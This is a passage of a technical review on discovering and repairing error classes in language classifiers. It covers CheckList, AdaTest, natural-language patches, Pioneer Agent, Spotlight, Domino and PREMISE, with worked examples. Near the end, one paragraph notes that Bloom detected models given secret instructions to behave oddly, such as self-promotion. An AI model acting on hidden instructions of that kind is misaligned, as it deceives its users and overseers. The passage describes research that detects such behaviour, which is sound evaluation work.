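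Three rounds may also be too few to judge by. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20, using only ten passages to keep the work affordable. In each round they collected 550 sentences from each of three groups of workers. The first group wrote without seeing any model, the second tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round. Experts wrote a separate test of about 1,000 sentences on the same passages, without trying to fool any model.

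For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences produced the most accurate model. Then their benefit levelled off, while the adversarial sentences kept helping. By round 20, the model trained on errors from the updated model made 26% fewer mistakes on the experts' test than the model trained on ordinary sentences. It also did better than the model trained on errors from the unchanging model, so some of the benefit came from finding new errors after the old ones were corrected.

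This is the strongest support for the view that corrections add up, because the test was independent of the errors. But it took nearly 7,000 checked sentences about ten passages to train the final model, and nobody tested it on any others. A maintainer who stopped after a few rounds would have done better to collect ordinary examples.

### Editing an example until its label changes

Each correction can also be made more informative. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to change a labelled text as little as possible so that a different label became correct. They then trained models on both versions. Nie and colleagues contrast this with their own method, in which people write entirely new examples.

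The five film reviews show why a pair can help. The shortcut about "no" came from the review "no surprises and very few laughs". Somebody could add an edited copy, "no surprises and plenty of laughs", and label it positive. Everything the two versions share now occurs once under each label, so only the edited words can explain why the labels differ.

Adding the new review changes the scores for "no dull moments" from 0.035 negative and 0.014 positive to 0.029 negative and 0.028 positive, which nearly removes the shortcut. The model still narrowly classifies the review as negative because it hasn't learned a better basis for judging it.

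In the same example, "surprises" also occurs in both versions, so the model now gives it almost no weight either, although "no surprises" is a real complaint about a film. Joshi and He (2022) raised this objection in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, where they found that a model trained on such pairs learns the features people edited but may fail to learn equally genuine features they left alone. The pairs can even strengthen existing shortcuts. For example, if most people turn a good review into a bad one by swapping an adjective, the model may learn little beyond adjectives.

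Joshi and He suggest finding ways to get people to make more varied edits. That is a reasonable defense of the method, but somebody has to notice which kinds of edit are missing, so a maintainer would again have to know something about the class of error.

### Rules in plain English

In all these methods, the maintainer supplies examples and hopes the model infers the right rule. Murty and colleagues let the maintainer state the rule in a sentence, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good." They call these statements natural-language patches.

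Their system has one component, the gate, which estimates the probability that the rule's condition holds for a given text. Another, the interpreter, predicts a label from the text together with the rule's consequence, here "food is good". The system then mixes the interpreter's answer with the original model's:

final prediction = g × (interpreter's prediction) + (1 − g) × (original prediction)

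where g is the gate's probability. Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 30% chance of being positive, the interpreter gives it 98%, and the gate is 95% sure that the rule applies. The final figure is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 95%. For "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", a gate probability of 2% would leave the original prediction almost unchanged. Some rules simply dictate a label ("If review gives 0 stars, then label is negative") and need only the gate.

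Both components have to learn to use rules they have never seen. Murty and colleagues trained them on artificial reviews containing invented words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next. Only the rule showed whether a wug restaurant was good, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising words. After this training, a maintainer can add, change or delete rules without retraining.

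To write rules for real data, the researchers read 10 to 20 of the model's errors in each area. They then tested rules for slang terms on restaurant and shop reviews, and on 67 control sentences that used the same terms literally.

| Correction | Reviews with slang | Same terms used literally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 100% |
| Replace the word automatically | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Put the rule in front of the text, without a gate | 85.2% | 70.1% |
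| Rule with gate and interpreter | 93.2% | 100% |

Fine-tuning matched the rules on the slang reviews after only 16 labelled examples, but accuracy on the control sentences fell. On two other tasks, fine-tuning took more than 100 examples to match one to seven rules.

A stated rule covers more than the errors that prompted it because the maintainer has guessed what class they belong to and described it. The guess can be wrong, and the gate can misjudge where the rule applies. In a task of determining from a text whether two people were married, seven rules together raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9, but six of the seven lowered it when used alone. The gate often applied a single rule where it didn't belong, but when given all seven it could usually at least pick the most suitable one.

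The system also can't combine rules, and every new rule makes it slower. Murty and colleagues found that the largest language models of 2022 still had trouble following such rules when given them as instructions. Those models are now several generations old.

### Repair loops in 2026

Recent systems combine and automate several of these ideas. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Fastino Labs built for small models that do a single job, such as sorting customer messages. A large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs the whole process. It starts from a log of the small model's answers in which a person or another program has marked the failures and supplied corrections.

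The system first groups the failures and decides which groups training could fix. It sets aside those with outside causes, such as wrong labels or ambiguous inputs. Then it checks whether each remaining weakness is systematic by writing new inputs that should trigger it. If the small model seems to confuse two labels, the system writes inputs on the border between them. If the model seems to fail on long messages, the system lengthens messages that the model handled correctly until the model fails. A similar check on Text Analytics would have included "I am a plumber" before anyone decided what was wrong with "I am a racial minority".

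The new training set contains the corrected failures and many similar-looking inputs with a different right answer. The similar-looking inputs guard against shortcuts like the one Ribeiro and Lundberg's model learned about immigration. If the small model has been fine-tuned before, the system also replays some of its earlier training data.

After retraining, the new model has to pass two tests. By default, it must get at least 96% of the logged failures right, and it may fail on no more than two of a sample of inputs that the old model handled correctly. If it fails on more than two, the system goes back to the previous version.

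Atreja and colleagues tried this on a model that sorted messages into 30 categories, such as translation requests and questions about flight status. The model got 2,546 of 2,999 messages right, or 84.9%. Many of the 453 errors fell into clear groups. For example, it mislabelled 40 questions about flight status, 39 of them as requests for the time, apparently because such questions often begin with "how long". The system built a training set of 1,254 examples, and the retrained model correctly sorted 450 of the 453 messages the original got wrong and 197 of a sample of 198 it got right. The run took an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

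Atreja and colleagues summarise this as an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two figures measure different things. The old model got 84.9% of all messages right, while the new model got 99.3% of the old model's failures right. More importantly, the corrected failures were part of the training data. The result shows that the observed cases were fixed with little damage elsewhere, but not how the new model would do on new messages from the same error classes.

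Of the last three errors, one was a mistake in the data, a question about the weather labelled as one about replacing a bank card. The system tried to fix the other two by adding 17 examples and retraining, but the score on the old failures dropped to 98.5%, so it restored the earlier version.

A second set of experiments did use unseen test data. Atreja and colleagues simulated three waves of user logs for seven tasks, with a growing share of examples that would teach a model something false. They compared their system with naive retraining on everything in the logs, including many wrong or missing corrections. On the five tasks scored by accuracy, their system finished 16.5 to 43 points ahead.

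The abstract describes naive retraining as degrading "by up to 43 points", which overstates what happened. The 43 points are the final gap on a set of trivia questions. Naive retraining fell only from 34.0% to 33.1% on those questions over the three waves, and it was already 39.5 points behind before the first wave.

A more controlled comparison on mathematics problems gave every method correct labels. Their system scored 72.2%, against 64.4% for training on everything and 71.2% for training only on clean problems that had never been in the logs. The one-point lead over clean data is about six of the 572 test problems. The lead over training on everything is much larger, so careful selection of what to learn from the logs clearly matters. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the logged failures taught the model something that clean examples could not.

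Pioneer Agent adopts part of error-class discovery by grouping errors and probing each group before training. Its defenders could fairly say that this does not weaken the original view, since every group still begins with errors the model actually made. But this also means the system can find only classes whose errors show up in the logs. It will miss a class if users have not yet run into it, or if whoever marks the answers makes the same mistake as the model.

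## The view that expected behaviour should be written down and tested

Pioneer Agent needs a log of failures before it can start. Software engineers usually write tests before they have one. The engineer who wrote the payroll program would, for example, check that ten hours of overtime at a base rate of $20 comes to $300, and would rerun the tests after every change. Because the tests are based on what the program should do, they can catch the mistyped 1.4 before anyone loses money.

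People can write down some of what they expect from a classifier, even though they can't write down the right label for every sentence. For example, "The food is not poor" isn't a complaint, and changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline shouldn't change its sentiment. Each of these expectations covers many inputs. People who favour this approach argue that a maintainer who generates hundreds of those inputs and runs them through the model can see a class of error directly, instead of finding the errors one at a time.

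### From one flipped answer to a rule

A model should give the same answer to two sentences with the same meaning, and this expectation is easy to state. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) built a method to search for violations of it. The method starts with a single sentence that the model handles correctly and ends with a search-and-replace rule.

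1. Paraphrase the sentence. Translation programs turn it into Portuguese and French and back into English, which gives many rewordings. A score compares the probability of getting the rewording x′ from the original x with the probability of getting x back unchanged:

   S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

   The search treats the two sentences as equivalent if the score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using people's judgements.

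2. Look for a flip, meaning an equivalent x′ for which the model's answer f(x′) differs from f(x). One program that answered questions about pictures replied "pink" to "What color is the tray?" and "green" to "Which color is the tray?"

3. Generalise the change. The smallest edit here is "What" → "Which". The search also proposes versions that include a neighbouring word ("What color" → "Which color") or only its part of speech ("What" plus any noun → "Which" plus the same noun).

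4. Filter the candidates. A rule survives only if it is expected to preserve the meaning at least 90% of the time. "What" → "Which" fails, because it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" The version that requires a noun passes.

5. Choose a short list that flips as many predictions as possible, with little overlap between rules. A person then goes through the list and rejects any rule that changes the meaning after all.

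Most of the rules that Ribeiro and colleagues list each flipped between 1% and 4% of a model's correct predictions. The "Which" rule flipped 3.9% for the picture program, and four rules together flipped more than 10%. In a classifier of film reviews, replacing "movie" with "film" flipped 2%, and replacing "is" with "was" flipped 4%. Adding a second question mark flipped 3% of the correct answers from a program that answered questions about a paragraph. These percentages are shares of all correct predictions, including those for sentences that the rule doesn't change, so the flip rate among sentences that contain "movie" must be higher than 2%.

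A rule can also suggest the cause of an error, which a single flip rarely does. The picture program was trained only on questions that began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", never "Which". It also made errors on "colour", probably because the training data used American spelling.

The researchers asked 26 people with graduate-level training in the field to write their own rules for the picture program and the review classifier. These experts' rules flipped 3.0% and 3.3% of correct predictions, while the automatically found rules they accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%. Reviewing the found rules also took less time than writing new ones. The review was still necessary, because the experts accepted on average fewer than nine of the 20 rules for the picture program. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in", which turned "What is on the background?" into "What is in the background?"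 but also changed questions in which the two words mean different things.

Accepted rules can also generate training data. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied them to the training examples and retrained both systems, the error rate on new sentences altered by the same rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for the picture program and from 12.6% to 3.4% for the review classifier.

These rules can only reveal paraphrase sensitivity, though. A model that labels "I am a racial minority" and every rewording of it as negative is consistent, so someone has to specify what the label should be to catch the error.

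### CheckList and its three kinds of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a broader method called CheckList, in which the tester fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities that most language tasks need, including vocabulary, negation, robustness to typing errors, names, the order of events, fairness, and working out who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test. A cell can hold several specific behaviours, called functionalities, such as "negating praise makes it negative", and each has its own group of test sentences.

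A minimum functionality test is a simple input with a stated answer. If Y is the set of acceptable labels, the model passes when

f(x) ∈ Y.

For "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Y contains positive and neutral.

An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not matter, and the model passes when

f(x′) = f(x).

One example replaces San Jose with Denver in a tweet to an airline. To avoid counting trivial changes, Ribeiro and colleagues recorded a failure only if the label changed and the model's probability moved by more than 0.1.

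A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should push the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive. If s is the sentiment score, the model passes when

s(x′) ≤ s(x) + 0.1,

where the 0.1 again allows for small wobbles.

The invariance and directional tests need no labelled data, so a tester can run them on any pile of tweets. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form:

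R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another. In a paraphrase test, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two outputs must be equal.

A model can satisfy relations like these without giving correct answers. A classifier that gave every text the same neutral score would pass both the San Jose test and the "You are lame" test. Only the minimum functionality tests would expose it, and they require someone to supply the correct answers.

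### A template worked through

To produce hundreds of test sentences, testers usually write a template with slots, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a list of words for each slot. With two negations, two verbs and three things, the program produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all with the same expected label. CheckList can also blank out a word and use a language model to generate replacements. For "I really ___ the flight", it generates "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative lists.

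The naive Bayes classifier trained on five film reviews is small enough to test this way on paper. The functionality is "praise with a negated complaint is positive", and the template is "A {praise} film with no {flaw} moments". Four words of praise and three flaws give 12 sentences. The classifier knows "fun", "powerful" and "film" from its positive reviews and "no", "boring" and "predictable" from its negative ones. It ignores every other word in the template. Its labels are:

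| | dull | boring | predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| fun | positive | positive | positive |
| powerful | positive | positive | positive |
| charming | negative | negative | negative |
| moving | negative | negative | negative |

Six of the 12 labels are wrong, so the failure rate is 50%. The two scores are closest for "A charming film with no dull moments", at 0.00104 for negative and 0.00095 for positive.

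The pattern of failures is more informative than the failure rate because it shows that the classifier has not learned anything about negation. It gets a sentence right only when it knows the word of praise, which then outweighs "no". Filling the first slot with only "fun" and "powerful" would have given a failure rate of 0%, and using only "charming" and "moving" would have given 100%. The failure rate of a template test therefore depends on the word lists as well as the model, and it doesn't estimate how often the model will fail on real reviews.

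### What CheckList turned up in commercial systems

In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold as services. The table gives the failure rates for some of their tests.

| Expectation | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words are neutral | "That is a private aircraft." | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Changing a place name changes nothing | Cuba → Canada | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
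| Changing a person's name changes nothing | Sharon → Erin | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| An added insult doesn't raise the score | "You are lame." | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| A negated complaint is not negative | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| The same, with the negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| The present opinion outweighs the past one | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% |

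The researchers chose to print tests with high failure rates, so the table doesn't show how good the services were overall. It does show whole classes of error. Each row describes a set of inputs, and in several rows the failure rate is far higher than an ordinary accuracy figure would suggest.

Ordinary test data can fail to reveal a class of error even when it contains the relevant sentences. A BERT model trained on film reviews was 91.5% accurate on held-out review sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the tests with the negation at the end. Many real sentences with "not" in them presumably contain other clues to their sentiment, and the test template removes those clues.

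Microsoft's classifier is also hard to reconcile with the view that correcting enough single errors will fix a model. Its team had been through many rounds of finding errors, some of them reported by customers, fixing them and adding examples to its benchmarks, one of which covered negation. Ribeiro and colleagues then spent about five hours with the team, who thought up roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many errors they had not known about. Some of the team's ideas for tests were also new to the researchers, including hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied negation, as in "I wish it was good".

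It is less clear which part of CheckList makes it effective. In a controlled study, 18 people who knew the field spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Six had no help, six had the list of capabilities, and six had both the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
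| Sentences or pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Errors worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The templates multiplied the number of test cases by about 40 but raised the number of errors found by less than one per person. Most of the gain came from a short list of things to think about. Each group had six people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that these testers were limited mostly by a shortage of ideas.

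### The limits of a tester's imagination

The main objection to writing expectations down is that people test for the failures they can imagine, and the model may fail somewhere else. CheckList's fairness tests are an example. They included the template "I am a {protected group} {noun}", which produces sentences such as "I am a black woman". All three commercial services correctly labelled every one of these sentences neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this showed only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests", not that they were fair.

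Two years later Ribeiro and Lundberg gave AdaTest tests of this kind that the model had passed, and it found the error on "I am a racial minority" in only one round. The earlier testers had the right topic and sentence pattern but had not thought of that phrase.

Microsoft gave a similar example in its account of AdaTest. A commercial classifier correctly labelled "I have never been happier" as positive, but labelled "I don't think that I've ever seen a nicer town" as negative. Errors like this are obvious once seen, but hard to find by hand because they occur only with very specific phrasings.

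AdaTest gives the job of thinking up phrasings to a language model and leaves the judging to a person. This is much the same division of labour that worked for the rewriting rules in 2018. The tests sit in a tree of topics, like folders on a computer. "Sensitive" might contain "Racial" and "Immigration", each with its own tests and perhaps further subtopics. The search then goes round an inner loop:

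1. The user opens a topic that contains a few tests. They can all be tests the model passes.
2. The program picks several of them, seven by default, and puts them into a prompt for a language model, originally GPT-3. It tends to place the tests closest to failure last, where they influence the output most.
3. The language model writes a large number of similar tests, typically 25 to 150.
4. The program runs them through the classifier and sorts them by failure score. For tests that say a sentence should not be negative, the score is the classifier's confidence in "negative".
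5. The user reads only the top few. They discard "I am tired of being silenced", which really is negative, accept "I am a racial minority", and sort the accepted tests into topics.
6. The accepted tests go into the next prompt, so the next proposals tend to lie closer to whatever the classifier gets wrong.

None of the sentences in one user's accepted tests is positive. Yet the classifier's confidence in the positive label rose from zero for "This is not good" to 0.28 for a complaint about a pizza, 0.6 for a similar one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

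The inner loop runs inside an outer loop, the repeated correcting and retesting that exposed the shortcut about immigration. Once the user has collected enough failures, they usually fine-tune the model on them and restart the inner loop with new proposals. In Ribeiro and Lundberg's repair experiment, these rounds usually fixed the chosen topics without breaking others.

A test tree built for one model is also a good starting point for testing another. Google's classifier passed all the immigration tests that Microsoft's had failed, but one round of new proposals revealed that it labelled "I am an immigrant myself" as negative.

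### How much more people find

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in a study of ten experts, who tested Microsoft's sentiment classifier and the text-completion model GPT-2. For each combination of model, topic and tool, the experts began with four passing tests and had eight minutes to find failures. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. An expert found fewer with AdaTest in only one of the 80 cases, and the difference was a single test.

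CheckList's designers had already covered some of the topics. The Microsoft classifier failed 4% of their tests of plainly positive sentences and 0% of their tests of negated praise. The experts still found many failures in both. For instance, the classifier correctly labelled "I will not be coming back" as negative, but switched to positive when the writer added that they would find somewhere better.

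A second study involved 24 people with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for harmless political statements that Perspective, a classifier used to moderate online comments, would label toxic. They spent five minutes on each topic with an improved version of the Dynabench interface, in which people think up the sentences themselves, and then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

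Because AdaTest always came second, some of that gain may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as productive.

Both studies counted failing sentences, not classes of error. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but a search that moves from one failure to similar sentences will naturally find many failures of the same class, so five times as many failures need not mean five times as many classes. A smaller case study gives some idea of the difference. A bilingual speaker looked for translations that got people's gender wrong and found 4 failures by hand and 32 with AdaTest. By hand, the tester had combined 15 subjects, such as "my mom", with 11 predicates, such as "is a doctor", while the failures found with AdaTest involved 30 subjects and 27 predicates. The number of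 failures rose eightfold, but the range of subjects and predicates only a little more than doubled.

This is a fair but incomplete reply to the objection about imagination, since a language model does suggest things that people miss. One software team had already used CheckList on a program that picks out tasks from meeting notes. They had checked that swapping one name for another made no difference, but had not thought of pronouns. Using AdaTest, they found that the program could treat "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature" differently.

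A person still chooses the topics and decides which proposals are valid, and that takes knowledge a language model may not supply. In the study of political statements, participants wrote tests on behalf of the other side as well as their own. Independent raters judged whether they might themselves post the statements written for their side, and they approved tests by people on their side twice as often as tests by people from the other side.

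### Automated test writing since 2025

Ribeiro and Lundberg's users still read every test they kept. Recent systems remove most of that work too. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a person needs about an hour to write five to seven templates. In its system, a language model writes both the description of a functionality and the templates for it in minutes. Five existing classifiers then vote on each test sentence. If all five give the expected label, the system drops the sentence as too easy. If three or four do, it keeps the sentence. If two or fewer do, the expected label or the sentence may be faulty, so a language model rewrites the test.

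On four small sentiment classifiers, these tests had an average failure rate of 30.9%, against 16.0% for CheckList's tests and 8.9% for ordinary test data. The comparison favours the new system because it had discarded every sentence that all five voters got right, and two of the four classifiers tested were also voters. The final set also includes sentences that were altered by attack programs to fool a classifier, so part of the failure rate doesn't come from ordinary wording.

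The vote has a more serious drawback for anyone looking for error classes: when most classifiers share a weakness, they outvote the correct label. All three commercial services failed at least 90% of the tests with a negation at the end. If these services had been the voters, the system would have sent nearly all of those tests to be rewritten.

Xing and colleagues also compared templates written by people with templates written by language models. On the small sentiment classifiers, the two did about equally well. On four large language models doing the same task, the expanded tests based on human templates had a failure rate of 35.3%, compared with 20.5% for those based entirely on a language model's templates. The researchers suggest that a language model tends to write sentences typical of its training data, which other language models handle well. On the other task, judging whether two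 sentences mean the same, the language model's templates exposed slightly more errors. So a language model may widen a person's search but still have blind spots, some of which it could share with the model under test.

Automated testing also produces false alarms. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research, such as "paraphrasing should change nothing", and programmed 36 of them. They ran about 560,000 tests on three language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4. The failure rate averaged 18% but ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. The 80% rate came from swapping two entities in a one-way relationship, after which the model should have reported the opposite relationship.

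The researchers then read 937 of the flagged cases and found that only about 60% were real failures. If that held for all the tests, the true failure rate would be closer to 11%. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the testing program, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. A maintainer who trained the model on every flagged case would teach it many wrong answers.

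Other researchers start from the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published on how their language models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a system that turns each statement in these documents into a few scenarios, writes test prompts for them, and has a judge model score the answers. Testers have less to guess about what to test, because the developer has said what it wants. However, many published statements are hard to test from outside. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) found that prompts could test only 29 of 56 documented safety claims about two recent models, and that an existing benchmark covered 17 of those. They also found that people confirmed just 19 of the 312 failures flagged by automatic checks.

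A carefully tuned judge can do better than that when the behaviour is clear. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that turns a written description of one behaviour into many test conversations. One model interprets the description, invents scenarios and plays the user, and another scores the results from 1 to 10. On 40 conversations, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores. The tool also distinguished ordinary models from versions with secret instructions to behave oddly for nine of ten odd behaviours. In the tenth case, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

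The choice of model matters a great deal at the earlier stages. When Gupta and colleagues asked for questions that would reveal political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant. In another test, the model being tested had instructions to become steadily more peppy. On average, it scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points higher when other models did. A tester who used only GPT-5 could easily have concluded that there was little to find.

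Gupta and colleagues recommend Bloom for measuring a behaviour a researcher has already decided to study, and another tool, Petri, for exploring what a model might do. Someone testing Text Analytics with a tool like Bloom could quickly learn how often it mislabels people's plain statements about themselves, but they would first have to suspect that such statements were a problem.

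## The view that the model's own errors should reveal the classes

People who mine a model's errors run the model on a large set of labelled inputs, collect the mistakes and look for what they have in common. They don't need to suspect a weakness first. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) points out that an image classifier could do badly on a certain pose, background or kind of lighting, and developers will not have labelled their data for all of these.

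How we choose to represent a class of errors affects which errors can be grouped together. "I am hard of hearing" and "I am a racial minority" share only the words "I am" and concern different topics. Grouping by topic may separate them, while grouping by shared words may put them with "I am a plumber".

### Regions of a representation

Before a neural network produces a label, it turns the input into a list of numbers called a representation. Similar inputs tend to get similar lists, so researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for regions where the model does badly.

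The Spotlight searches for one such region at a time. It has a centre μ and a number τ that controls how narrow it is. If input i has the representation xᵢ, its weight is

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0).

An input at the centre has weight 1, and the weight falls to 0 with distance. The program then moves and resizes the spotlight to make the weighted average loss as large as possible:

maximise Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

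Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on input i, and S is the spotlight's minimum size. Suppose one text has a loss of 3 and all its neighbours have a loss of 0, while three texts elsewhere lie close together and have a loss of 2 each. With no minimum size, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst text, for an average loss of 3. If S is 2, that text can supply at most half of the total weight, so the average there is at most 1.5. The spotlight then selects the group of three, where the average is 2.

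This matters in practice because the worst single errors often come from faults in the data. d'Eon and colleagues tried the method on a sentiment classifier trained only on English sentences, using 20,000 Amazon reviews. Almost all of the reviews with the highest losses were mislabelled, such as one that called a CD "a waste of money" but had four or five stars. The first spotlight covered reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently labelled negative. The next two covered long-winded reviews of novels and reviews that mentioned customer service, such as returning a product.

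A person still had to work out what the reviews in each spotlight had in common. d'Eon and colleagues found this hard to do by reading the reviews, so they listed the words that were unusually frequent in each spotlight. The words for the first spotlight included "que", "como" and "por". Images were easier to interpret. For a network that predicted gender from photographs of faces, the spotlights showed side views, young children and shadowed faces, among others. The results were less clear for chest X-rays and for questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

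The Spotlight uses the representation of the model under test, which may not contain a distinction that the model has learned to ignore. *Domino* describes a method that instead takes representations from a separate network, such as CLIP, which places pictures and text in the same space. The method needs only predictions from the model under test, so in principle a customer of a commercial service could use it.

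Domino assumes that the data come from several groups and estimates what each group looks like. This is called a mixture model. In Domino's version, a group j has a share of the data, a typical region of the representation space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The program adjusts all of these to maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where zᵢ is the representation of input i, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the representation. With γ at 0, the method would group similar inputs whether or not the model got them right.

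Suppose a bird detector wrongly reports a bird in a photograph of an empty sky. There are two groups of equal size. In group A, 95% of the photographs contain a bird, and in group B, 95% do not. The detector reports a bird in 95% of both groups. The photograph looks a little more like those in A, so P(z | A) is 0.2 and P(z | B) is 0.1. If γ is 0, the photograph belongs to A with a probability of two thirds. If γ is 1, the two products are

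A: 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0095
B: 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0903

and the probability that it belongs to B, the group of false alarms, is about 90%.

Domino names a group by averaging the representations of its members, subtracting the average representation for their most common true label, and picking the phrase whose representation best matches the result.

The researchers tested this on 1,235 cases in which they had weakened the model on a known slice by making a subgroup rare, tying the label to an irrelevant feature or corrupting some labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the tests on ordinary photographs, it ranked the right name first among thousands of phrases for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on how the researchers had created the weakness.

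For models trained on the photographs, using the model's own representation scored nearly 15 points lower than using CLIP's. The score was the share of the ten strongest members of a found slice that belonged to the planted one. The gap was much smaller when the weakness came from an irrelevant feature, presumably because a model that relies on a feature also represents it. On photographs with that kind of weakness, sorting the data by true label and prediction worked better than the mixture model.

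Domino still missed almost two thirds of the slices that were known to exist. The tests covered photographs, chest X-rays and brain signals but no text, so its success rate on a sentiment classifier's errors could be quite different.

### Patterns of words

With text, a maintainer can skip the representation and look for words that turn up mostly in the model's errors. The difficulty is that a large vocabulary contains an enormous number of word combinations, and many will be more common among the errors by chance. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, address this with a method called PREMISE. It uses the minimum description length principle, which prefers whichever description lets you store the data in the fewest bits, counting the description itself:

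total cost = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the length of the list of patterns, and L(D | M) is the length of the data once the patterns are known. A pattern is worth including only if it saves more bits than it takes to write down.

For example, suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and "how many" appears in 12 questions, ten of which are errors. To keep the sum simple, treat "how many" as one word. Recording which 12 of the 100 questions contain it takes

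log₂ C(100, 12) = 49.9 bits,

where C(100, 12) is the number of ways to choose 12 questions out of 100. Recording the errors and the correct answers separately takes

log₂ C(20, 10) + log₂ C(80, 2) = 17.5 + 11.6 = 29.1 bits.

Keeping a separate record for "how many" saves about 21 bits. Suppose "ducks" appears in ten questions, two of them errors, the same as the overall error rate. Its separate record takes 42.3 bits instead of 44.0, so it saves less than two. Naming a word from a vocabulary of 1,000 takes about ten bits, so only "how many" saves enough to be worth adding to the list.

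PREMISE can also treat words as alternatives, which helps with synonyms and spelling variants. A later summary, *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023), lists error patterns for a program that answers questions about pictures. One pattern combines "what" with any one of "color", "colors" or "colour". Others involve counting, position ("on top of") and reading signs. A newer program had some of the same weaknesses, but not the one about colours.

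The method also finds patterns among correct answers, including some suspicious ones that a search of the errors alone would have missed. The program almost always got "who took the photo" right, because the answer in that data set was nearly always "photographer". For questions about the time on a clock, the answer was usually a placeholder for a word outside the program's vocabulary, and the program got credit for producing the placeholder.

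On artificial data with known patterns, seven competing methods did poorly, often returning thousands of patterns where only a few existed. Hedderich and colleagues also fine-tuned a program that picks out names in text. It improved significantly more with examples that matched the error patterns than with randomly chosen ones, so the patterns helped show what to correct.

Word patterns are easy to read, but they can't represent a class, such as sarcasm, whose members share no distinctive words. PREMISE might find "I am" in a batch of mislabelled self-descriptions, but a maintainer would have to notice that the model labelled "I am a plumber" correctly.

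For language models that write out their reasoning, the revealing words can be in the output. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach the right answer. They collected phrases of three to six tokens (words or parts of words) from the attempts and calculated, for each phrase g,

a(g) = P(correct answer | the attempt contains g).

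Wang and Chen kept only phrases that appeared at least 20 times and in at least 0.1% of attempts, then took those with the lowest accuracy. In a small model trained on school mathematics problems, these failure phrases appeared in about 7% of attempts, which succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. They measured this on attempts from later in training than the ones that supplied the phrases, so picking the worst phrases does not by itself explain the gap.

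Many of the small model's failure phrases were about checking its work, including "let's recheck". In stronger models, they tended to name operations, such as "the inverse of A". Wang and Chen say that a phrase is a sign of trouble and does not cause the failure. A maintainer who blocked "let's recheck" would probably remove the sign without fixing the problem. The questions were not always too hard, since for 46% of the questions where an attempt contained a failure phrase, another attempt was right.

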